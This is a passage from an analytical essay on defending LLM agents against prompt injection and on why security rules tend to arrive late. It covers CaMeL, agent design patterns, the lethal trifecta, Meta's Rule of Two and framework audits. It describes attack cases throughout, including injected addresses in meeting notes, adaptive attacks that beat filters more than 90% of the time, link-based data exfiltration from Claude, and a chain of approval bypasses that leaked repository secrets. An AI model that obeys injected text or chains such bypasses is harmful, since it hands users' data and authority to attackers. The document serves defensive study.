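Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains it with an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Alice asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If Mallory has added text to them, that model may return Mallory's address. The privileged model will then use the assistant's authority to send the document to a recipient Mallory designated,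 which is the same problem that occurred at Tymshare.

The researchers designed a system called CaMeL to close this gap. It would handle Alice's request as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the request and nothing else. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, to get the notes, extract the name and address, get the document and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. Text in the notes cannot add a step.
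3. When the program needs information from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. It can require the answer to have a particular form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, its label records that.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. For example, the policy may always allow reading the notes but allow sending only to addresses that Alice trusts. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask her to approve the message.

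Mallory can still put a false address in the notes, but the check in step 5 would catch it. Mallory could also change the document's name so that the assistant sends Bob something confidential. A policy could prevent this by checking the label that records who may read each document.

CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its labels are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, because holding a labelled value does not grant access to anything. They are closer to the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues. The design can also protect Alice's privacy, because the quarantined model can be small enough to run on her computer, so the company that hosts the privileged model need not receive her mail.

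The paper claims that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they use. The design is a better reason for confidence than the benchmark result, because the interpreter applies the same policy no matter how an attacker words an instruction. But a benchmark cannot show whether ordinary people would write good policies.

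CaMeL's developers say it does not fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If the policies are too strict, users will face constant requests for approval and start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself. CaMeL is also a poor fit for open-ended requests. If Alice asks the assistant to do whatever Julia's latest email says, her request does not contain enough information to write the program.

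### Six design patterns

In June 2025, a group that included some of CaMeL's designers took a more modest approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could be reliably safe with current models. They asked instead which useful agents developers could build safely if they gave up some flexibility. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this:

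| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | The agent cannot use what it finds to decide what to do next |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Outside text can still change the content of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get a wrong answer about itself |
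| Dual LLM | Willison's privileged and quarantined models | Outside text can still change the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text, as in CaMeL | Outside text can still change the content of a message |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | It protects only against some attacks in the user's own request |

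For example, Alice might ask her assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. If the assistant's plan is fixed in advance, it reads the calendar and then sends one message to the boss. A calendar invitation from Mallory cannot add another message or change the recipient, though it can change the message's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this to control-flow integrity, an older defence that keeps a program to its intended sequence of steps.

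The patterns deliberately limit what agents can do, and ten case studies show how much. In one, a customer-service chatbot can only direct people to the settings page to change a password. Nine months later, Meta introduced a support assistant that could start a password reset itself.

### The lethal trifecta

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote for people who build agents. Users who connect their own tools to an agent also need a rule, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered one that same month. An attacker can steal data from any agent that combines three things:

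- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

He was responding to reports from researchers in the preceding weeks of such flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a GitHub tool and GitLab's chatbot, and he lists 14 earlier cases going back to April 2023. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But they cannot do this for combinations of tools that users put together themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such combinations easy. GitHub's MCP tool had all three properties by itself, since it could read issues posted by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

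The older principle here is confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended against Trojan horses.

Willison thinks that outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to give up. Even that is difficult, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image or opening a link. Anthropic, for example, restricted its Claude chatbot to web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, city and employer through the sequence of links that Claude followed. Anthropic then removed the exception.

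The rule covers only theft. An email can still cause harm by telling the assistant to delete all of Alice's mail, which doesn't require sending anything out.

### Tests of filters and training

Developers could avoid most of these restrictions if they could train models to ignore injected instructions or filter those instructions out beforehand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, most against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had usually tested their defences against a fixed set of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program.

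Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored how well each one worked and used the results to write better ones. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past defences by hand. These are some of the results for automated attacks on defences against prompt injection:

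| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to look for attacks | Above 90% |
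| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to look for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

A standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. In a set of scenarios that both the automated search and human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent and the humans, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

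Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office instructions. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of harmless mail. Training on known attacks failed because attackers could invent new ones.

These success rates do not predict how often a real attack would work. The attackers had large amounts of computing power, and against some filters they also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Mallory, who sends one email to a stranger's assistant, has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the resources required. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. CaMeL, which five of the researchers had also worked on, was not among the twelve defences, so the paper does not show how well it would withstand the same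 effort.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a more recent test of 27 models, using injected instructions that appeared to be part of the user's task. On average, the cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action about 60 percent of the time and the leading models about 19 percent. One leading model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The test used one researcher's own attacks, however, and a model that resists a fixed set may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

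### Meta's Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the lethal trifecta into a broader rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of these things in one session:

- **A:** process untrustworthy input
- **B:** have access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** change something or communicate externally

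Property C includes deleting mail, which the trifecta left out. If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta credits Willison's trifecta and a similarly named rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Chromium's rule allows a component to have at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, being written in an unsafe programming language, and running with high privileges.

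Developers can choose which property to give up, and each choice has a different drawback. Alice's email assistant could read only messages from people she trusts, but she would have to handle the rest herself. It could work without access to her real mailbox, which would make it safe but nearly useless for email. Or it could read everything but send messages only to approved recipients, or only after she has checked the draft. The last choice keeps the most useful functions but depends on Alice reading what she approves. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule poorly suits agents that work in the background.

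It can also be hard to count an agent's properties correctly. A developer might have concluded that Cline's triage bot had only properties A and C, because it had no publishing keys, but its shared cache gave it a path to those keys.

Meta's own support assistant, introduced the following March, had all three properties. It took requests from anyone, had access to the account system and could start password resets. The rule therefore required a reliable check on each reset. Meta intended the software to compare email addresses, but a bug let requests skip this check. A company can follow the rule in its design and still be exposed if the check does not work.

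### Dropping to the writer's privileges

The strictest rule, which David C quoted in December 2025, lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. He wanted a simple way to apply least privilege to models that he considered impossible to secure completely.

Java's stack inspection similarly restricted trusted code while an applet was on the stack. That restriction ended when the applet finished, but an email stays in the prompt, so an agent that has read one message from Mallory would remain restricted for the rest of the session.

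According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the proposal's author admitted that it would massively limit agents. Willison's two-model design avoids much of this limitation by restricting only one of the models. The quarantined model reads Mallory's email and has no more authority than Mallory. The privileged model never reads the email, so it can keep Alice's authority.

### What agent frameworks check

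Most of these rules were public by the end of 2025, but they protect only the people who apply them. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools, so the framework's defaults matter a great deal.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LangChain (including its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three provided tool gating, which lets the developer decide which tools an agent can call. None provided per-call authorization by default, which is a check outside the model on whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed.

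He illustrates the difference with an agent that handles payments for a merchant. One of its tools changes the bank account that receives the merchant's money. Suppose an injected instruction leads the model to call this tool with the attacker's account number. LangChain handles the call like this:

1. It looks for the tool in the list that the developer supplied, and finds it.
2. It checks that the account number has the right format, which it does.
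3. It runs the tool, and the merchant's money now goes to the attacker.

LangChain has confirmed that the agent is allowed to change the account, but not that it is allowed to replace it with this one. The developer could remove the tool, but that would also block legitimate changes.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that checks each call before the tool runs. Leaving out one check that prevents repeated payments, it allows a call only if:

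tool ∈ T, v_k ∈ A_k for every restricted value k, and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling

T is the set of permitted tools, v_k is a value the model supplied, and A_k is the set of values allowed in that position. The condition on the amount applies only to payments and refunds. In the example, the tool is in T, but the only allowed account is the merchant's own, so ScopeGate refuses the call with the attacker's account and the money continues to go to the merchant.

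A person has to write the sets of allowed values and store them where the model can't change them. Otherwise an attacker could get the model to add a new account to the set and redirect payments to it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to the values in a request as well as to the name of the tool.

In tests with mock payments, ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also stopped all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that revised its attack over 40 rounds, and allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test. An earlier version rejected amounts greater than the ceiling but mistakenly accepted the special value "not a number", because that value is not greater than anything.

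The paper is a preprint by a single author, who tested his own product. He did not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the frameworks, which leave these checks to developers. Stripe's servers may also perform checks that its public code does not show. ScopeGate cannot stop a harmful call that stays within the policy. For example, a dishonest customer whose account is on the list could still get a refund under the ceiling that the merchant does not owe.

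Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August 2026, found no built-in limits of this kind in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The finding is based on running LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspecting the code of the other two. The paper comes from researchers at VotalAI, which sells a product that adds such limits, so both papers come from people with a remedy to offer. But the main finding is easy to check because the frameworks' code is public.

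Finished agents have similar weaknesses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' computers, and three similar agents. All four, including IronClaw, which was built with security as a main goal, put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt. They also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Pirch and colleagues conclude that running such agents safely requires detailed knowledge and careful configuration, but that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws.

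### Protocols and industry guidance

*Delegation Without Trust* examines the July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules. The rules use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives a token, and under MCP's rules each token works with only one server. If a dishonest server obtained Alice's calendar token, it could not use the token to read her mail.

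This does not help against Mallory's email, because the agent would present a valid token to the right mail server. The paper therefore still classes MCP as vulnerable to confused deputies. MCP also has no way to narrow an agent's authority when the agent hands part of a task to another agent. The agent that forwarded a payment request from an invoice inbox had the same problem.

Industry guidance now largely advises developers not to rely on the model to enforce limits. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends fixed limits on tools and actions that text in the prompt cannot override. It suggests adding filters alongside these limits but warns against relying on detection alone. It also mentions forbidding the full trifecta for riskier uses, and leaves companies to weigh the loss of usefulness. OpenAI's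 *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) told companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorized to take, which is the same point Hardy made about the compiler's license.

The most specific advice came in September 2026 from Gee Rittenhouse and three other specialists at Amazon Web Services, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their main principle: "The model is never the control." They recommend that software refuse every tool call unless a policy allows it, which they consider the most important pattern for securing agents. They also want agents to retrieve data with the permissions of the person they are serving, so that an employee can't use a company assistant to see everyone's salaries. They would require a person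 to approve high-impact actions, however confident the model is.

A survey of agents that manage computer networks makes a similar recommendation, which Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* calls a "propose-commit split". The model can investigate a fault and draft a change, but separate software decides whether to apply it. This may slow repairs during an emergency, when an automated agent would be most useful.

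All of this is advice to companies that deploy agents. It does not change what developers get by default from LangChain or LlamaIndex.

### Defaults in products

Some products changed their defaults in 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether each action can go ahead, so the user does not have to approve it.

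Willison reports one of the tests that Anthropic published to support the change, in which 1,053 paid developers each saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command while working with the agent. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The result supports Sinofsky's doubts about warnings in Outlook. It is also a problem for the Rule of Two, which relies on human approval when an agent has all three properties.

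Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. In 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted, for example, that auto mode could recognize a malicious software package if a project's instructions presented it as a normal part of running the project's tests. If the scenarios were fixed in advance, as the description suggests, the Trajectory Labs test resembles those that Nasr and colleagues criticized.

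Later that month, Willison wrote about a case in which auto mode allowed a malicious program to start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it. He agreed with Rehberger that, where an attack is possible, people should run such agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, comes closer to what Willison recommends. It uses fixed rules that injected text cannot change to restrict the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Users have to turn it on. Willison reports that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said it "is not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it for people at higher risk.

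## Why the rules came late

Lockdown Mode protects only the ChatGPT users who turn it on, much as Amazon's safer metadata service at first protected only the customers who chose it. The table below lists the dates for each system. For the five agents at the bottom, the fourth column gives the date the operator fixed its own product.

| System | Public warning | First documented harm | Safer default or repair | Time from harm to default or repair |
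| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tymshare's compiler | 1988 | About 1977 | Optional repair, date unknown | Unknown |
| Macros in documents | 1989 | Summer 1995 | July 2022 | 27 years |
| Mail sent by scripts through Outlook | March 1999 at the latest | March 1999 | 2001 | About 2 years |
| Forged requests | February 1997 | December 2007 | 2020, in Chrome | 12 years |
| Clickjacking | 2002 | February 2009 | 2020, in Chrome, for sites that rely on cookies | 11 years |
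| ActiveX controls | About 1996 | 1999 | October 2006 | 7 years |
| Java applets | 1997 | August 2012 at the latest | January 2013 | 5 months |
| FTP bounce | July 1995 | Unclear | Late 1990s, on many servers | Unknown |
| Amazon's metadata service | August 2014 | Spring 2019 | Mid-2024, for new types of server | 5 years |
| Google's metadata service | 2012, for SSRF in general | None known | About 2013 | None |
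| Outside access to AWS accounts | Mid-2010s at the latest | None known | Still optional | None |
| EchoLeak | February 2023 | None known | 2025 | None |
| Copilot Studio | February 2023 | None known | January 2026 | None |
| Comet's access to local files | August 2025 | None known | Early 2026 | None |
| Cline's triage bot | December 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Days |
| Meta's support assistant | 2012, for human support staff | April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 6 weeks |

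Ten of these sixteen systems caused documented harm. In eight of the ten, someone had publicly described the flaw beforehand, from about two months earlier for Cline to about fifteen years earlier for Java. The exceptions are Tymshare's compiler and Outlook.

In most cases, then, the knowledge existed before the rules were adopted, and adoption often came years after the first victims. Among the seven older systems for which both dates are known, the median time from first harm to safer default was seven years. The agents' operators acted within weeks, but Oracle also did so when it only had to patch a bug.

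The remedy was often available too. The 1997 cookie standard contained a rule much like the one Chrome adopted in 2020, and administrators could block macros from the internet before Microsoft blocked them for everyone.

### Costs that fall on other people

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Its first example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

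Anderson concludes that problems are likely when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers if it fails. He cites the economist Hal Varian, who pointed out that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. A later survey, *Information Security Economics*, compares an insecure computer to a coal fire because part of the harm from each falls on other people.

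Amazon's metadata service fits this explanation best. Amazon could change how the service gave out credentials, but the loss in 2019 fell on Capital One and about 106 million people whose data the bank held. The explanation may also explain why companies so often act after an incident, since public anger, lawsuits and regulators can shift some of the loss to the company that could have prevented it. Two senators asked for an investigation of Amazon in October 2019, and Amazon released the new service the next month. An analyst made a similar point in 2000, when he listed potential liability among Microsoft's reasons for the Outlook update.

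This explanation fits Tymshare badly. The company had modified the compiler, ran the operating system and lost its own billing records, so nobody had more reason or more power to protect that file. Microsoft also suffered from its own products when ILOVEYOU forced it to take email servers offline.

### What a safer rule breaks

Anderson's second economic argument concerns products that become more valuable as more people use them. A company that sells an operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, so it tries to make their work easy. Compulsory security would make that work harder and so "subtract value". It can be rational for the company to release a product early, attract developers and repair the security later. But by then customers have built systems on the insecure version, and a repair will break some of them.

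Office macros are the clearest case of a rule delayed because people relied on what it would block. Microsoft had known since 1995 that documents from strangers could carry viruses, but businesses depended on macros. Even in 2022, when it began blocking macros in files from the internet by default, feedback led it to withdraw the block for a few weeks. Google temporarily rolled back new cookie restrictions in Chrome in 2020 for a similar reason.

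Agent developers have fewer existing customers to protect, so the main drawback of a security rule is that it makes the agent less useful. An assistant that can't send mail after reading a stranger's message is safer, but many people want an assistant so that it can answer such messages.

Compatibility does not explain every delay. When Holzinger and colleagues removed the shortcuts from Java's library, they measured no slowdown on a standard set of test programs. Cline's developers took more than five weeks to respond to Khan's report, then removed the bot within half an hour of the report's publication, so the bot can hardly have been essential. Meta had intended its software to compare email addresses before resetting a password, and no customer had asked it to leave that check out.

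### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People may also put off a rule because they have taken a risk many times without loss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. An O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's boosters, failed, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven.

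Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes how engineers came to accept damage to these seals. They had expected none, but when a flight came back with some, they analysed it and decided it was acceptable because a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. They used that decision as the baseline for judging the next flight, and gradually accepted more damage. By mid-1985 the seals were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as a sign that they understood the problem.

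Vaughan stresses that these people were following NASA's rules. They produced the required analyses, and each decision seemed routine when they made it. Schedule pressure was also part of their ordinary work, so nobody had to order them to ignore a danger.

Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applied the idea to computer security years before anyone connected language models to email. Johann Rehberger applied it to agents in December 2025, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red). He argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger important actions, and that when most of these actions turn out well, people become less careful or stop supervising. They then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and shortcuts that were supposed to be temporary become the normal way of working.

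Willison (2025) responded that he had been worrying for some time about a similar question, whether anyone would care about prompt injection if it had not yet caused serious economic harm that made headlines. The next month, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. He included himself among the people who gave such agents almost unlimited control of their computers, and said he thought "oh, it's fine" each time nothing bad happened.

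The worst outcome he imagined was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. The February 2026 attack on Cline, a coding agent, was similar but smaller. It used Cline's publishing system to install unwanted software on other people's computers, though the software was not malicious and did not spread itself.

Forged requests and outside access to AWS accounts both fit the explanation well. Published warnings about forged requests go back to 1997, but the first documented victims came ten years later, so a developer could easily have concluded that the danger was theoretical. For outside access to AWS accounts, there is no known victim and the protection is still optional.

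People may feel safe because they have seen no losses, which can explain a delay before the first documented harm but not the 27-year delay for macros after 1995. Macro viruses soon became so common that nobody at Microsoft could have believed there were no attacks, so the later delay must have had another cause.

In Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers persuaded themselves that the damage was safe. AI companies, by contrast, openly warn their customers that an agent might compromise their computers, as Rehberger observes. Companies that give this warning recognize the risk but may have passed it to their customers, which is closer to Anderson's explanation.

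### Knowledge that stays with specialists

Rehberger writes that the steady stream of demonstrated attacks indicates designers and developers are either unaware of the problem or accept it. If they are unaware, the existing warnings did not reach the people building the new systems.

Watkins's web development classes had never covered forged-request attacks, and even security specialists had overlooked Sitaker's post about them. The builders of Meta's support assistant may likewise not have studied how hackers deceived Amazon's telephone staff in 2012, although there is no direct evidence either way.

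One way to test this explanation is to look at what happened after somebody told the people responsible. If ignorance was the obstacle, they should have acted quickly once it was gone:

| Who received a private report | What happened next |
| --- | --- |
| MetaFilter | Fixed the flaw within two days |
| Microsoft, about EchoLeak | Fixed it before publication and before any known harm |
| Perplexity, about local files | Fixed it before publication, after one incomplete repair |
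| Oracle, about Java | Prepared a fix but held it for a scheduled update, and attackers struck first |
| The New York Times | Fixed the flaw about a year later, after publication |
| Cline's developers | Did not act until the report was public |

The first three fit the explanation well, and the last three fit it badly. However, a report can reach an organization without reaching anyone able to act on it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), an American patient-safety website's summary of Vaughan's book, attributes the disaster partly to knowledge being scattered across separate parts of NASA, a problem made worse by secrecy within those parts. A report sent to a newspaper's security address or a small company's inbox can also fail to reach the right people. The New York Times had the information, but it may not have reached the paper's web developers.

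These reports were also about particular products. Someone who receives one learns that a page or tool has a security flaw, but may not learn the general rule and may make the same mistake in the next product.

### Paying for one bypass at a time

Many companies pay bug bounties to researchers who report security flaws. Elad Meged of Novee Security argues that these bounties can encourage a company to fix individual flaws and leave a bad design in place. His argument appears in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, published shortly before he was due to present his findings at the 2026 Black Hat conference.

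Meged tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own code repositories, with either the default settings or those the company recommended. In the attack on Anthropic's agent, the description of a proposed code change contained shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent extracted the commands and got approval to run them because they looked safe. It then posted the output, which included secrets, in the public discussion of the change. Approving harmless-looking commands and publishing output by default were each reasonable, but together they leaked the secrets.

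Anthropic paid Meged and fixed the flaw. From the fix, he could see where the company now drew the line between safe and unsafe, so he knew where to look next. This happened several times. By the last round, he could still recover secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing a file or leaving a trace in the logs. He thinks each payment signals that the company considers the matter closed while the underlying exposure remains. He prefers the wording used by Google, which called its repair an "Update to the Trust Model" and so acknowledged a problem in the design.

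An older calculation in Anderson's paper helps to explain why repairing one flaw at a time is a weak defence. Suppose a large program contains a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year will find about one:

1,000 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1

A defender who does ten million hours of testing a year will find about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that they include the one the attacker found is only about 1 percent. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would require ten times as many hours, but his argument holds with either set of numbers.) The defender does much better if a single change removes a large class of bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents one common kind of memory error.

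In this model, people find bugs at random. But attackers and paid researchers may look in the same places, which would make a bounty more likely to uncover the flaw that an attacker would have used.

Meged concedes that paying for reports is right, that Anthropic treated him well and that its fixes were not "inadequate or lazy". Each fix closed the hole he had reported. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he builds agents that test other companies' security. The companies had exposed their own repositories, so their delay in changing the design is hard to blame on indifference to other people's losses.

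Of the cases in the table, Comet's access to local files fits his argument best, although the accounts of that case do not mention a bounty. Perplexity blocked one way of naming files, Zenity found another, and Perplexity blocked that too. Macros fit it badly, because Microsoft understood the general danger from the start and did not need a series of researchers to reveal it. Google has even used bounties to support a major redesign, Site Isolation, which changed how Chrome keeps websites apart. In 2018 it offered up to twice the usual reward for certain bugs in Site Isolation.

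### Hindsight and missing cases

All these explanations assume that the rules were late and that people had enough information to act sooner. Both assumptions are questionable, because the table was compiled mostly by starting from attacks that people remember and looking back for warnings.

Knowing how an event turned out changes how people judge what led up to it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates three forms of it, in which people misremember their own predictions, feel that the event was bound to happen, or feel that they could have foreseen it. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on the bias, and reports that experiments have produced it in different age groups and cultures.

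The same bias may affect professional investigators. In *Investigators are human too*, a 2025 study of how people judge patient-safety incidents, participants assigned more responsibility to hospital staff when the outcome was worse. They rated the incidents as fairly avoidable however serious the outcome, averaging about 4 out of 5. The authors suspect that hindsight bias raised these ratings but did not test for it directly.

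Vaughan found the same problem in accounts of Challenger. A flight in January 1985 had returned with the worst O-ring damage so far, after three nights on the launch pad at about 20°F. The engineers suspected the cold, but they had no proof that it was responsible and did not expect such a run of cold weather again. Vaughan calls this a weak signal, though it looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows that cold destroyed Challenger a year later. Other signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with damage.

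The warnings in the table may also have been easy to overlook when they appeared. Someone who already knows about forged requests can easily find the few relevant sentences in the cookie standard, but in 1997 they were a small part of a technical document, and web developers had many other dangers to consider. Some warnings turned out to be wrong, or at least premature. Researchers expected macro viruses to become common in Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect, but they never did. Nobody has counted how many warnings a company would have had to act on to catch the ones that mattered.

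In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors an account of the same patient's care with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no harm. A researcher could similarly give security engineers the 2014 warnings about Amazon's metadata service, include the Capital One breach for only some of them, and ask them all how urgent a repair had been.

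An attack that a rule prevents leaves no record, which also makes it hard to tell how often rules come late. Suppose engineers discover 100 flaws and fix 50 of them in time, and attackers exploit ten of the other 50. A historian who starts with the attacks will find ten cases in which the rule came late, and might conclude that rules always follow incidents, although half the flaws in this example were fixed first.

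The table includes several systems with no known victims, which reduces this distortion but does not remove it. Most of these systems are listed because a researcher published a flaw. A limit that designers included from the beginning, and that nobody got around, would probably not appear. For example, Java's first applets could not open files on the user's computer. That rule may have prevented many attacks, but nobody can count them.

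Hindsight and missing cases weaken the claim that rules usually come late, but they do less to excuse the particular delays. Microsoft warned developers in about 1996 that scripts could misuse otherwise safe programs, so the risk was known at the time. Hindsight also can't explain the years of delay after the first harm, when people already knew an attack was possible.

### Rules against the wrong danger

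Rules written early can also be bad. When Sinofsky defended the timing of the Outlook update in 2000, he said software makers could hardly prepare one before they knew what attackers were targeting. Digital signatures for ActiveX controls may be an example of what he meant. They helped against controls written to do harm but not against the misuse of legitimate ones, which proved the greater concern.

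Bad rules are hard to remove. Herley (2016) observes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an attack can prove a system insecure but nothing can prove it secure. A successful attack will refute a claim that a measure is enough, but no observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary, because a system without it may merely have been lucky so far. New information can therefore only "ratchet upward" the list of things people are supposed to do, according to the part of the abstract that Schneier (2016) reproduces in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*.

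Herley's lecture on the same subject, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), uses passwords as an example. Experts told people to choose strong, random passwords and never to use the same one twice. For someone with N accounts, whose passwords each contain b random bits, Herley calculates the amount to memorize as:

N × b + log₂(N!)

The first term covers the passwords, and the second covers which password belongs to which account. For 100 accounts at 40 bits per password, the total is 4,524 bits, equivalent to memorizing 1,361 digits of pi. Almost nobody could follow the advice from memory, but no evidence could show it was unnecessary.

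This is a serious objection to adopting every rule researchers propose. It applies less to rules that reduce what a program can do, since a company can observe directly whether the program still works with less authority. It is also a good reason to measure a rule's drawbacks before making it compulsory, as Google did with its redesign of Chrome.

### Site Isolation

Chrome divides its work among processes, which the operating system keeps out of one another's memory. A renderer process turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Until 2018, pages from different websites could share a renderer, for example when one site displayed another in a frame, and Chrome relied on checks inside the renderer to keep their data apart.

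An attacker who took control of a renderer could avoid those checks. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that the attacker could also send Chrome's main process a forged request for another site's cookies or saved passwords. The main process has the authority to read every site's cookies and passwords, so it would be a confused deputy if it trusted the request.

Site Isolation gives each renderer pages from only one site. If an attacker's page takes over its renderer or reads the renderer's memory, that memory should not contain another site's private data. The main process can also check each request against the renderer's site. Google was still adding some of these checks in July 2018.

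Google's engineers began work on Site Isolation to contain attacks that exploit bugs in Chrome's renderer, and businesses could turn on an experimental version from Chrome 63, in December 2017. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in the way most processors work. It could let a web page read any data in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) announced that by July, Site Isolation was running for 99 percent of desktop Chrome users. Google described a Spectre attack by a website as a theoretical possibility, so Site Isolation became the default before any such attack was known to have caused harm.

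Site Isolation is an imperfect counterexample. Google says it had pursued the project for several years "independently of Spectre", but Reis and colleagues acknowledge that Spectre made it more urgent. The Register noted in *Google's ghost busters* (2018) that Google had first called Site Isolation an additional boundary between websites and later presented it as a necessary defence against Spectre. The disclosure of Spectre probably led Google to enable Site Isolation by default sooner, without anyone first having to suffer an attack.

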